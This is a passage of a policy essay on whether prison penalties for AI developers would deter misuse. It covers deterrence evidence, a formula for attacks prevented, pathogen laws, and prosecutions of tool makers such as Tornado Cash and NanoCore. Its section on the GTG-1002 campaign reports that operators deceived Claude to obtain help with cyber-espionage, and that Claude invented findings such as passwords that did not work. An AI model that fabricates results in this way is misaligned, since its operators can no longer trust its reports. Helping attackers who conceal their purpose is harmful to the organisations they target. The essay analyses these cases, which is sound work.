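The threat of prison encourages developers to take precautions that protect them from punishment, and these do not always reduce the danger. If the law bans any model with a certain capability, however well guarded, a developer who has already built one gains little legal protection by monitoring its customers more closely. If courts accept a published safety plan as proof of care, developers will publish plans, including useless ones. How the law defines the offence may therefore matter more than the length of the prison sentence.

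### What prison adds to a fine

Fines are a weak deterrent when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for. Bankruptcy limits what the company can lose, so it has too little reason to prevent the harm. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article.

Suppose a start-up worth $1 billion has a model that could contribute to an attack costing $50 billion. A $20 million precaution would reduce the chance of that attack by a tenth of a percentage point. The precaution is worth $50 million to society (0.1% of $50 billion), so the company ought to take it. But even if the law made the company pay for all the damage, the company could lose only its $1 billion, so the precaution is worth just $1 million to its owners. A larger fine can't change that, because the company has nothing more to pay with.

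A fine can't take more than a developer has, but a founder with no money left can still be imprisoned. This argument for prison is strongest for small companies and independent open-weight projects. It is weaker for the largest AI companies, which could pay very large fines. The threat of prison is also limited, because no one can serve more than a lifetime, whether an attack kills a hundred people or a million.

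Legislators who want to hold executives criminally liable have an American precedent in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a national supermarket chain that kept food in a rat-infested warehouse in Baltimore. He knew of the problem and said he had left it to capable subordinates. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction under federal food law. Prosecutors had to show only that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation, and that he had failed to do so. An executive can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

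Park was fined $250. Prison terms under the responsible corporate officer doctrine are rare and short. Two executives of an Iowa egg company received three months each after a salmonella outbreak in 2010, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016. Courts have applied the doctrine mainly to food, drugs and similar matters of public health. If Congress extended it to AI, an executive could not avoid liability by making sure nobody told her about bad test results. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses a recklessness standard instead.

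### How companies respond to punishment

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) is the best summary of the evidence on companies. It is a review for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy. The reviewers searched 41 databases and other sources for research on legal measures against corporate crime, including unpublished work, and judged 265 studies eligible. The crimes were mostly financial or environmental. The reviewers averaged the results separately for each type of measure and for individuals, companies and geographical areas. They also separated snapshot studies from those that followed offending over time. The table gives the snapshot results for individuals and companies.

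| Measure | Effect on individuals | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | Too few studies to say | Very small deterrent effect, just short of statistical significance |
| Punishments | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| Regulatory policies, including inspections | Small deterrent effect, from only two studies | Large deterrent effect in eight studies that compared groups; no reliable effect in eighteen that measured correlations |
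| Several measures together | Small deterrent effect | Small deterrent effect |

Combined measures were the only type with a consistent effect on both individuals and companies, but their average correlations were only about 0.1, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In some of the studies of punishment, heavier sanctions were associated with more financial crime by individuals. The reviewers tentatively suggested that punishing companies might work better for such crimes than punishing people, which would weaken the case for imprisoning researchers.

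The review does not show that punishment fails, because many of its averages came from a handful of studies and had wide margins of error. In the studies that compared groups of companies at a single point in time, the result for punishment was compatible with either a large deterrent effect or a large increase in offending. But Simpson and colleagues found that studies with weaker designs tended to report stronger deterrence, so better research might shrink even the small effects in the table.

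Several of the same researchers repeated the exercise two years later with 58 studies. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) again found that only combined measures deterred consistently. Inspections looked more promising than before, and the researchers suggested that consistent inspections with some cooperation or education could have a substantial effect on companies.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would combine prison with a new federal department, compulsory approval and the threat of losing the right to operate. This is much closer to the combinations that seem to work than a statute that only created a 20-year offence, which would rely on the measures with the weakest support. But if the Act did change developers' behaviour, it would be hard to tell how much of the change was due to prison.

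### How many attacks a penalty could prevent

We can put the argument so far into a formula:

share of attacks prevented = k × r × (1 − d)

- k is the share of attacks that depend on a developer under the law.
- r is the share of those that the penalty leads the developer to block, beyond what it would block anyway.
- d is the share of blocked attackers who succeed by another route.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks by people working alone, with k at 0.6, r at 0.3 and d at 0.5. Of these, 600 depend on a developer under the law, and the penalty leads developers to block 180. Half of those 180 attackers find another way, so the law prevents 90 attacks, or 9% of the total.

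In a second case, a state with its own specialists and models attempts 1,000 attacks, with k at 0.1, r still at 0.3 and d at 0.95. Only 100 of the attacks depend on a developer under the law. Developers block 30 of those, but all but one or two of the 30 succeed anyway, so the law prevents 0.15% of the attacks. Developers are equally responsive in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from the attackers' alternatives.

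A longer prison sentence can raise only r. If developers became perfectly careful and r rose to 1, the law would prevent 30% of the lone attacks and 0.5% of the state's. No change to the penalty could prevent more, because k and d depend on who supplies the attackers and what else they can use.

Banning developers from building a capability, rather than penalizing them for releasing it carelessly, changes all three terms. It raises k because it also covers attacks with stolen or leaked models. It can raise r a great deal, since safeguards stop only some misuse of a model, while a model that was never built cannot be misused. But developers would have to give up a product instead of adding a precaution, so more of them may defy the ban or leave. The ban could raise or lower d, depending on which countries joined. Attackers would have few substitutes if every country with capable developers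 took part. If only one country did, they could turn to foreign models, and d would rise as rivals caught up.

The table adds three invented cases to the two above.

| Illustration | k | r | d | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone attackers, penalty for careless release | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 9% |
| State, penalty for careless release | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.15% |
| Lone attackers, ban in most countries | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 50% |
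| Lone attackers, ban in one country | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 6% |
| State, ban in one country | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.8% |

With these numbers, a ban in one country prevents fewer lone attacks than the milder law, even though developers obey the ban much better. This result assumes that d is 0.9. A lower value would suit someone who expects foreign models to stay well behind, and at 0.5 the same ban would prevent 28% of lone attacks.

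The formula counts attacks but doesn't measure how bad they are. It also leaves out attacks that succeed because the law has deprived defenders of something useful.

### The case for penalties

Some people who build these systems want a ban. Global News quoted two of them when Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in September 2026. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems, supported it because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for his employer, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the present course. Both know the industry from the inside and might be subject to the law themselves, but they are two people out of thousands, and they mainly fear loss of control.

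Their support does suggest why a criminal law might change behaviour more than the penalty alone would. A company that slows down by itself may lose customers and staff to rivals, but if every company is under the same law, each can slow down without losing them. An engineer who objects to a release can also say that it might be a crime, which is harder for a manager to dismiss than a personal worry. The threat of prison would then help people do what they already wanted to do, and r could be high even if prosecutions are rare.

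Developers of the most capable models are few, rich and easier for a government to find than a thousand unknown attackers. A decision at one company can also affect everyone who uses its model. Even a small reduction in harm can be worthwhile if the attacks are severe enough. If attacks would otherwise kill 10,000 people, preventing 9% of those deaths would save 900 lives.

The argument for a worldwide ban is harder to apply to misuse than to loss of control. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, former British defence secretary Lord Browne calls for Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states. He argues that every government could agree because no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. That is plausible for a system that would escape from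 whoever built it. But a state may well want an obedient model that helps its own hackers. Governments that would join a ban on the first kind of system might refuse to give up the second, and then d would stay high for the attackers they supply.

### What penalties could cost

The threat of prison can make people less willing to look for danger. The researcher in the last section's example had a memo recording that her model gave novices substantial help towards a biological weapon, and the memo would be evidence against her. A lawyer concerned only with protecting her from prosecution might have preferred that nobody ran the test. Where recklessness requires awareness of a risk, developers can reduce their chance of conviction by staying ignorant of it. A wider definition, like the one in ControlAI's draft, removes some of that advantage because failing to consider an obvious risk can also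 be reckless. But it also increases the risk that people are convicted for honest mistakes.

Defensive research is at risk for similar reasons. Someone who studies how a model could help an attacker needs a model with that ability, and often has to bring the ability out to measure it. An employer afraid of prosecution may cancel the project. The harm from losing such research can easily outweigh a small benefit from the law. In the state example above, the law prevented 1.5 attacks in 1,000, so if it also weakened defenders enough for two more attacks to succeed, the public would be worse off.

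Developers can also move abroad, beyond the reach of a law like ControlAI's draft. This would be easier for a small team that rents its computing power than for a company with large data centres and thousands of employees. According to Global News, a central argument against sweeping restrictions is that China could continue while the United States slows down. Sanders replied that the two countries would have to cooperate, as the nuclear powers did on arms control during the Cold War.

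### A precedent in biology

American biologists have already worked under the threat of prison. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, obtained plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to laboratories. Morse recounts in *Pathogen Security* (2015) that no law forbade Harris to have them, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Congress then ordered controls on transfers of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, which it called select agents. After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, the USA PATRIOT Act set a maximum of ten years in prison for possessing a biological agent without a peaceful justification. A 2002 law required laboratories to register and the government to vet everyone with access to select agents.

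Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, examined what happened to research on two select agents, anthrax and the Ebola virus. They compared it with research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the laws did not cover. Morse gives their figures for the number of research papers per million dollars of funding:

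| Subject of the research | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 82% |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 57% |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 35% |

Dias and colleagues concluded that select-agent research had become two to five times as expensive. The cost of a paper on the control bacterium also rose by about half, which suggests that the laws did not cause all of the increase. Morse lists other possible causes, including more expensive laboratory animals, a different mix of research, and universities requiring scientists to pay more of their salaries from grants. Funding also grew after 2001, and a field that suddenly receives a lot of money may spend it less efficiently for a while. The laws may have imposed a heavy burden, but we cannot determine its size from these figures.

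Scientists did not abandon the field. The total number of papers rose, more institutions took part, and new researchers arrived, though many did not stay. International collaboration declined on anthrax but not on Ebola. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated staff vetting as the most effective part of the system. Many also worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers.

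It is equally hard to say what the laws achieved. Laboratories reported no thefts of select agents between 2004 and 2010, but there is no good count from before the laws for comparison. Many of the agents also occur in nature, where a trained person could look for them. In the formula, d may be high for such a person even if every laboratory obeys the law. The controls make more sense against insiders, and investigators concluded that the anthrax in the 2001 letters probably came from a federal laboratory.

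The worry about accidental violations had some basis. Tom Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, kept anthrax samples he should have destroyed. According to Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?*, he faced prison and large fines, and was left with a record that could spoil his hopes of a military career.

The best-known case is that of Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, who told the university in January 2003 that 30 vials of plague bacteria had disappeared from his laboratory. Federal agents arrived in large numbers. Butler signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but later said the FBI had misled him into signing it. Prosecutors charged him with 69 offences, many of them unrelated to the vials. The jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI and of most of the charges about plague, but convicted him on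 47 counts. Three concerned a shipment of samples to Tanzania, and the other 44 concerned money, mainly clinical-trial payments that the university said he should have shared with it. The judge sentenced him to two years in prison.

Butler's supporters believed the government had ruined a scientist for reporting a problem. Prosecutors could answer that the jury had convicted him of real offences, mostly financial. Both descriptions are fair, and a researcher deciding whether to report her own missing vials would have noticed that the investigation extended from Butler's vials to his finances. Before the trial, the presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine had warned the attorney general that the case could discourage scientists from working on defences against bioterrorism.

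Laboratories kept reporting lost or released select agents. Morse cites a count of 727 such reports from 2004 to 2010, though the rules required laboratories to file them and nobody knows how many incidents went unreported. Butler reported his vials without the kind of protection that ControlAI's draft would give people who report accidental results.

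## What happened when makers of other tools were prosecuted

Cases about software are a closer guide to AI than the pathogen laws because a program, unlike plague bacteria in a laboratory freezer, can't be locked up once strangers have copies of it. Governments have investigated or prosecuted the makers of three programs that criminals could use: Tornado Cash, which hides where cryptocurrency came from; PGP, which encrypts messages; and NanoCore, which lets one person secretly control another's computer. A fourth program, Cobalt Strike, is used to test a company's security. Nobody charged its maker, which helped courts and police remove unlicensed copies.

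### The Tornado Cash prosecutions

Tornado Cash is the closest of the four to states misusing AI, because North Korean hackers used it. It runs on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network whose payments anyone can see. Users pay a fixed sum into a shared pool and later withdraw it to a new address. If 1,000 people have each paid in, an observer has one chance in a thousand of guessing who made a given withdrawal. In 2020 the founders gave up the power to change the program, so they could no longer keep thieves out of the pools, much as a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it.

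On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions that barred Americans from using Tornado Cash. It alleged that people had laundered more than $7 billion through the service since 2019. According to Ledger Insights' *NY Fed paper*, that sum included at least $455 million stolen on behalf of North Korea. Two days later, Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, one of the service's three founders.

A Dutch court convicted Pertsev, a developer of Tornado Cash, of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He said that he had wanted to give people privacy and had no technical means of preventing abuse, but the court thought he should have built in a way to act against it. According to the Dutch judiciary's summary, *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*, he had taken part in chat groups that discussed stolen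 money going into Tornado Cash, and kept making the tool more anonymous. The court traced $1.2 billion to 36 thefts, and singled out almost $450 million from a theft by North Korea's Lazarus Group.

The court's finding on Pertsev's state of mind matters most for AI developers. The court found that he "consciously accepted the significant chance" that the money came from crime, as translated in Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison*. Dutch law treats this as a form of intent, but it is close to what American law calls recklessness, the standard in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The case shows that a court can send a developer to prison for years without finding that he wanted his users to commit crimes. The conviction is not final. A Dutch court released Pertsev from prison while he appealed, and his lawyer was still arguing against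 the conviction in 2026, according to *Can Code Commit a Crime?* by the DeFi Education Fund, an American advocacy group.

American prosecutors were less successful against Roman Storm, another founder, whom they charged in August 2023. They alleged that he knowingly helped criminals, including the Lazarus Group, hide more than $1 billion, and that he kept the service running in breach of the sanctions. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the laundering and sanctions charges. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reported that prosecutors asked early in 2026 to retry him on both charges that October, while Storm was asking the judge to overturn his conviction. He could get up to five years in prison for the conviction and up to 40 more if a second jury convicted him on the other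 two charges.

The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, after a federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that it had no power to block the program's unchangeable code, because nobody owned that code. Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, wrote that the Justice Department would not pursue mixers (services such as Tornado Cash) for what their users did, as CryptoPotato's *DOJ Pushes for Retrial of Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm* notes. A developer who followed these events would have found it hard to estimate her chance of punishment.

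### What happened to Tornado Cash and its users

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that Tornado Cash's transactions fell by about 72% after the sanctions and stayed low. The study covered January 2020 to December 2023.

| Weekly average | Before sanctions | After sanctions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
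| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | 74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | 69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | 76% |

The program still worked, but it had become harder to use. Its main websites went offline, and some large cryptocurrency exchanges blocked transfers involving its addresses.

Tornado Cash's pools recovered better than its traffic did. Many users withdrew their money when the Treasury announced the sanctions, but deposits then built up again, and three of the four pools held more on average than before the sanctions. The exception was the pool for the largest deposits, which held most of the money. A fuller pool gives launderers more deposits to hide among, so Tornado Cash remained useful to them. The comparison somewhat overstates the recovery, because the earlier average includes 2020, when the pools were still filling up.

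The 72% does not measure a fall in money laundering, because Brownworth and colleagues could not tell thieves from people who wanted privacy. They also could not tell Americans from foreigners, and law-abiding Americans had the most reason to leave. The study had no unsanctioned mixer for comparison and did not follow users to other services. Pertsev was arrested two days after the sanctions, so it is impossible to say how much of the fall each caused. The sanctions threatened anyone in the United States who used the service, whereas the AI bills mainly threaten developers.

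The study has better evidence about block builders, the intermediaries that choose which transactions go into each new block of Ethereum's records. At first many of them kept including payments to and from Tornado Cash. On 17 August 2023 a federal judge upheld the sanctions, and by the end of the month builders responsible for 89% of blocks had begun to leave those payments out. Brownworth and colleagues think they did so because the ruling made the law clearer. But prosecutors announced the charges against Storm on 23 August, so the builders may also have been afraid of prosecution.

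One builder, Titan, then handled nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that the major builders still accepted, which was enough to keep the service going. Blocks containing these transactions paid lower fees on average, so money does not seem to have been the motive. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that those who kept processing the transactions did so on principle. Some people who publish open-weight models also believe in what they are doing, and a penalty just large enough to outweigh their profits may not stop them.

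The North Koreans had other ways to launder money. The Lazarus Group moved from Tornado Cash to another mixer, Sinbad, which the Treasury sanctioned in November 2023 and described as a favourite of the group. The authorities also seized Sinbad's website. By March 2024 the analysis company Elliptic was reporting that the group had gone back to Tornado Cash, although it was still under sanctions and Pertsev was awaiting trial.

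The pattern continued after the record theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, which American officials blame on North Korea. Howcroft, in *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul*, reports estimates that more than $600 million of it had passed through the exchange THORChain, though some of the money may have gone through more than once. Another $342 million went through a "coinjoin" service, which combines many people's payments into one. THORChain's co-founder Chad Barraford said that criminals would go elsewhere if it closed. What happened after the action against Tornado Cash and Sinbad supports his claim, though he has an obvious interest in making it.

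Prosecutions did influence at least one other company. In April 2024 American authorities charged the founders of Samourai Wallet, a rival privacy service, who later received prison sentences of five and four years. Within weeks zkSNACKs, which coordinated coinjoins for users of Wasabi Wallet, announced that it would stop. Others could still coordinate them, and according to Elliptic, a pseudonymous figure called Kruw coordinated most of the coinjoin service that the Binance thieves used. A pseudonymous coordinator is much harder to prosecute than a company with a known name and address.

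The companies that issued the stolen tokens froze about $2.85 billion of the Binance money, 45% of the total, so it got no further. These companies had kept the power to freeze tokens, which Tornado Cash's founders had given up. Tornado Cash is still in use. *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash* (Barrington, 2026) reports that in November 2026, a thief who had been quiet for two months began moving tens of millions of dollars through it.

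### PGP

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote the encryption program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), and somebody posted it to the online forum network USENET in June 1991. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition. Arthur reported in *The Independent* that exporting it without a licence could bring up to 51 months in prison. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years.

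Prosecutors would have had to show that Zimmermann broke the export law wilfully. He maintained that he had not put PGP on the internet himself, and his lawyer, Philip Dubois, told reporters that his client had only given it to friends. *Dubois' correspondence* also points out that no court had decided whether posting a program online counted as exporting it. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging anyone. They declined to explain why, and IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) records that they warned people not to infer a change of policy.

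By then PGP was available worldwide, and criminals could still use it to hide their crimes. Its source code was also on sale as a printed book, which a reader abroad could scan and turn back into a working program. The government relaxed most of its export rules on encryption over the next four years. The investigation may have made other programmers more cautious, but nobody seems to have measured criminal use of PGP before and after it. There was little reason to expect a change, since users kept their copies throughout.

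### NanoCore

Taylor Huddleston of Arkansas sold NanoCore for $25 on a hacking forum. Buyers could use it to steal passwords, read messages and switch on a victim's webcam. They infected or tried to infect more than 100,000 computers with it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Sentenced for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018), although another of the department's press releases about his sentencing mentions only "tens of thousands". Some of the attacks were on energy companies in Asia and the Middle East.

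Prosecutors charged Huddleston with aiding and abetting his customers' intrusions, not with hacking anyone himself. He pleaded guilty in July 2017, admitting that he had intended his products for malicious use, and in February 2018 he was sentenced to 33 months in prison. The Hacker News (2018) noted that it was rare to prosecute a tool's maker, and Huddleston's admission made this case simple. Few AI developers are likely to admit that they intended a general-purpose model for malicious use.

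The conviction stopped Huddleston, but other people had already made pirated copies of NanoCore. Graham Cluley's *NanoCore's author didn't hack anyone, but he was imprisoned anyway* points out that some of them offered it free to anyone unwilling to pay the $25. In August 2022 the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies listed NanoCore among the leading malware of 2021, more than three years after the sentence. The same list included several other programs for stealing information or controlling computers remotely, so a criminal who gave up NanoCore could use one of those instead.

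Huddleston also sold a licensing program called Net Seal. One customer used it to distribute malware to 3,000 people, who infected 16,000 computers. Stopping Huddleston and that customer would have been far easier than arresting all 3,000 users, but it would have worked only if the police had acted before the customer distributed the malware.

### Cobalt Strike

Security teams use Cobalt Strike to imitate an attack on their own networks and see whether anyone notices. Criminals used pirated copies of older versions in real attacks, including ransomware attacks on hospitals. Fortra, which owns the program, was a victim of the piracy, and no prosecutor alleged that it had a guilty state of mind.

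In April 2023, Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, an organisation through which health companies share information about threats, announced that they were using American court orders to disrupt the servers and domains behind pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, Fortra's security-testing tool (Microsoft, *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools*, 2023). Police forces in several countries, led by Britain's National Crime Agency, ran a parallel campaign called Operation Morpheus. They gave online service providers in 27 countries a list of 690 internet addresses, and 593 of these (86%) went offline.

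Two years after the campaign began, Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* claimed the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80%. Fortra also said the partners had seized more than 200 domains, and the average time between detecting a malicious server and removing it had fallen to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

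The 80% figure comes from Fortra, which sells Cobalt Strike and helped run the campaign. Fortra gave no counts and did not explain how it measured the change. The figure is for the fall in copies, although The Record's article is headlined *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. A few remaining copies could do a lot of damage, and criminals may have learned to hide theirs better. Even a real fall in misuse might not mean fewer attacks, because attackers could switch tools. In August 2022, before the campaign started, Microsoft's researchers reported that criminals and state hackers were adopting an open-source alternative.

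Still, this is the most encouraging of the four cases, in large part because the maker cooperated. Fortra could tell its licensed customers from pirates and had a commercial reason to help. If it had faced the threat of prosecution, it might have kept quiet about the problem. Microsoft warned at the start that the work would need persistence, and Fortra was still sending removal notices two years later.

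### Comparing the four cases

| Tool | Maker's state of mind | Copying | Upkeep | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado Cash | Knowledge alleged against Storm; conscious acceptance of a risk found against Pertsev | Code is public, but a new copy starts with an empty pool | None for the program; users depend on websites, exchanges and block builders | Other mixers, exchanges and coinjoins |
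| PGP | Wilful export suspected, never proved | Free and easy | Almost none | Few at first, many later |
| NanoCore | Intent admitted | Free pirated copies | Little from the author; attackers run their own servers | Many, some free |
| Cobalt Strike | No wrongdoing alleged | Pirated copies of old versions | Attackers need servers that investigators can find | Several, including open-source ones |

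A maker's intent determines whether a prosecutor can win, but the effect on misuse depends on whether attackers already have copies of the tool and whether they still need someone else's help to use it. Huddleston, the maker of NanoCore, admitted everything, yet the tool stayed popular for years. The largest claimed fall in misuse involved a company that had done nothing wrong.

None of the cases had a clean control group, meaning a similar tool in similar circumstances that the authorities left alone. So we can't know how much people would have used Tornado Cash in 2023 without the sanctions, or whether criminals would have moved away from Cobalt Strike anyway. Governments also tend to pursue tools that are already notorious, and use of these might fall anyway as fashions change. We can't get a usable estimate from these cases of *d*, the term in the earlier formula for the share of blocked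 attackers who succeed by another route. To measure it, researchers would have to follow the same attackers from one tool to the next.

A greater difficulty in applying these cases to AI is that the authorities acted after the tools were in circulation. Nobody can count the programs that people decided not to write because Huddleston or Pertsev went to prison. The American bill and ControlAI's draft are meant to deter people in this way, so the survival of NanoCore is weak evidence that these proposals would fail.

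### How AI models differ

The best reason to expect more from a law on AI is that frontier models are expensive to train. One man developed NanoCore and three people created Tornado Cash, but training a frontier model takes a large staff and a lot of computing power. If a law stopped a company from training one, a hobbyist could not do it instead. Once the weights are public, the cost of training no longer limits who can have the model, because anyone with the equipment to run it can copy it for almost nothing.

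Misuse of a hosted model is also easier to stop than misuse of any of the four tools, because the developer can cut off a user at once. An open-weight model is more like a pirated copy of NanoCore, and in some ways it is even harder to suppress. Tornado Cash becomes less useful when people leave because there are fewer deposits to hide among, but a downloaded model works just as well for one user as for a million. Investigators found pirated copies of Cobalt Strike through servers on the internet, but somebody can run a model on a machine with no internet connection. The falls of 72% and 80% therefore probably overstate what a government could achieve by acting against an open-weight model after its release.

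AI developers also replace their products quickly. An attacker who loses access to one model may wait only a few months before another company offers something as good, unless the law restricts that company too. Old copies of a model become somewhat less useful for computer attacks, because defenders fix the weaknesses it can find and use newer models to look for more. Knowledge that helps someone make a biological weapon may stay dangerous for much longer, because a defence against a disease can take years to develop.

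## Whether penalties on developers reach states

A state that wants AI for an attack can train models in its own laboratories, download open-weight models, steal a company's weights, or use foreign hosted models through covert accounts. An American or British law that punishes developers affects some of these four routes much more than others.

| Route | What a foreign criminal law can change |
|---|---|
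| The state's own laboratories | Very little, beyond forbidding its own citizens and residents to help |
| Open-weight models | Future releases by developers within its reach, but not earlier releases or foreign ones |
| Theft of weights | How well developers guard their models, and whether an employee dares to leak one |
| Covert accounts on hosted models | How carefully developers check customers, watch for misuse and close accounts |

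China has strong AI companies, so it would still have capable models if it lost access to every American one. North Korea has no comparable company and depends more on what others publish or sell. An American penalty could therefore limit North Korea more than China, although North Korean agencies can download the same open-weight models as everyone else.

A harsh law might even help a rival state recruit. In 1950 the American government revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California, because it suspected him of communism. It restricted his movements for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led the country's missile development. The parallel is loose, because the government objected to Qian's supposed politics, not his research. But a researcher whose work has become a crime at home has a similar reason to accept an offer from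 abroad.

### Why states protect their own researchers

A government that orders researchers to build a tool for attacks also controls the prosecutors who would have to charge them. It can exempt the work, keep it secret or bring no case. Some democracies openly exempt such work by law. The main American hacking statute, 18 U.S.C. 1030, exempts lawfully authorised work by the country's intelligence agencies. Britain's Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets a minister authorise acts abroad that would otherwise be crimes.

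Another country's prosecutors can bring charges instead, but international law limits whom they can put on trial. Serving presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers are immune from foreign criminal courts. Lower-ranking officials have a narrower immunity for official acts, and governments disagree about whether it covers hacking into another country's networks. The United States charges foreign officers anyway, so its main difficulty is arresting them. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens, and China's extradition law has a similar rule. The United States has no extradition treaty with either country, or with North Korea.

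When a state refuses to extradite its researchers, the chance of punishment in Becker's rule falls almost to zero. If a state researcher who stays in his own country has a 0.1% chance of serving a 20-year foreign sentence, his expected punishment is about a week in prison. If he refuses the work, he could lose his career or, in a dictatorship, his freedom.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Developers have the most control over the covert-account route, and a 2025 case shows how effective that control is. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that the company, which develops the Claude models, detected in mid-September of that year. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions,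 chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic based the estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of the group's requests. The estimate does not measure how much Claude added to the group's abilities, since a well-staffed spy agency could probably have done much of the same work more slowly by hand. The group relied mostly on publicly available security-testing software. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results.

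The operators had lied to the model about who they were and what the work was for. Their sustained activity led Anthropic to detect them, and over the next ten days it traced the operation, closed accounts as it found them, and warned victims and the authorities. But the group had already broken into some networks and, according to evidence Anthropic found, passed its access to other teams, which closing the accounts could not undo.

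Critics doubted the value of Anthropic's report. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Anthropic's claim of "high confidence" in its attribution and a security consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". He complained that the company had given defenders no indicators of compromise (technical traces by which others could recognise the attacker) and no hint of how it had identified the group. Outsiders cannot check the attribution or the 80–90% figure, and Anthropic sells AI for defensive work and used the report to recommend it. But Anthropic had little reason to invent an admission that attackers had used its own product to break into companies and government agencies.

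Anthropic did all this without the threat of prison, so these bans would not count towards *r*, the extra blocking that a penalty produces. A penalty might get a less careful company to watch its customers as closely as Anthropic does, but it might also discourage companies from publishing this kind of report, because a prosecutor could read it as an admission that their safeguards had failed.

### State users in 2026

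States have continued to use AI from several suppliers. Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2026) covers the year to June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026), Microsoft found Chinese state hackers using AI to look for software weaknesses and Russian ones using it to work faster and on a larger scale. North Koreans used it to write malicious software and to invent identities for workers taking remote jobs. Microsoft expects all three countries and Iran to use AI more.

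The uses have also become more ambitious. In February, Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* (2026) reported that government-backed groups were using AI especially to research targets and deceive people. On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) says that Google's researchers had for the first time found attackers automating the whole process from discovering a weakness to exploiting it. The researchers did not attribute every such tool to a state, but they reported that suspected China-linked groups were using language models to develop methods of attack, and that groups linked to Iran and North Korea were using AI in other operations. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) describes a group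 with links to China that was developing automated hacking software of its own, probably for espionage.

OpenAI's recent reports concern propaganda rather than attacks on infrastructure or biological weapons, but they show how state-linked users get access to its models. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, June 2026) describes two groups of accounts that the company banned. Both probably originated in China, where OpenAI does not offer its models, and the users had hidden their location. One group probably worked for a private company that had Chinese provincial governments as clients. In August OpenAI announced that it had banned another cluster of accounts, which originated in Russia.

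Closing an account works best when the user has no alternative. Yet OpenAI had reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it was increasingly finding attackers who seemed to use more than one company's models. In its June report it added that China's strategy for what the Chinese call "cyber special operations" emphasises running Chinese open-weight models on local machines. It could not say why the two groups had used ChatGPT instead. Their choice suggests that American hosted models still had some advantage for them, perhaps only convenience, and that losing access would hinder them somewhat.

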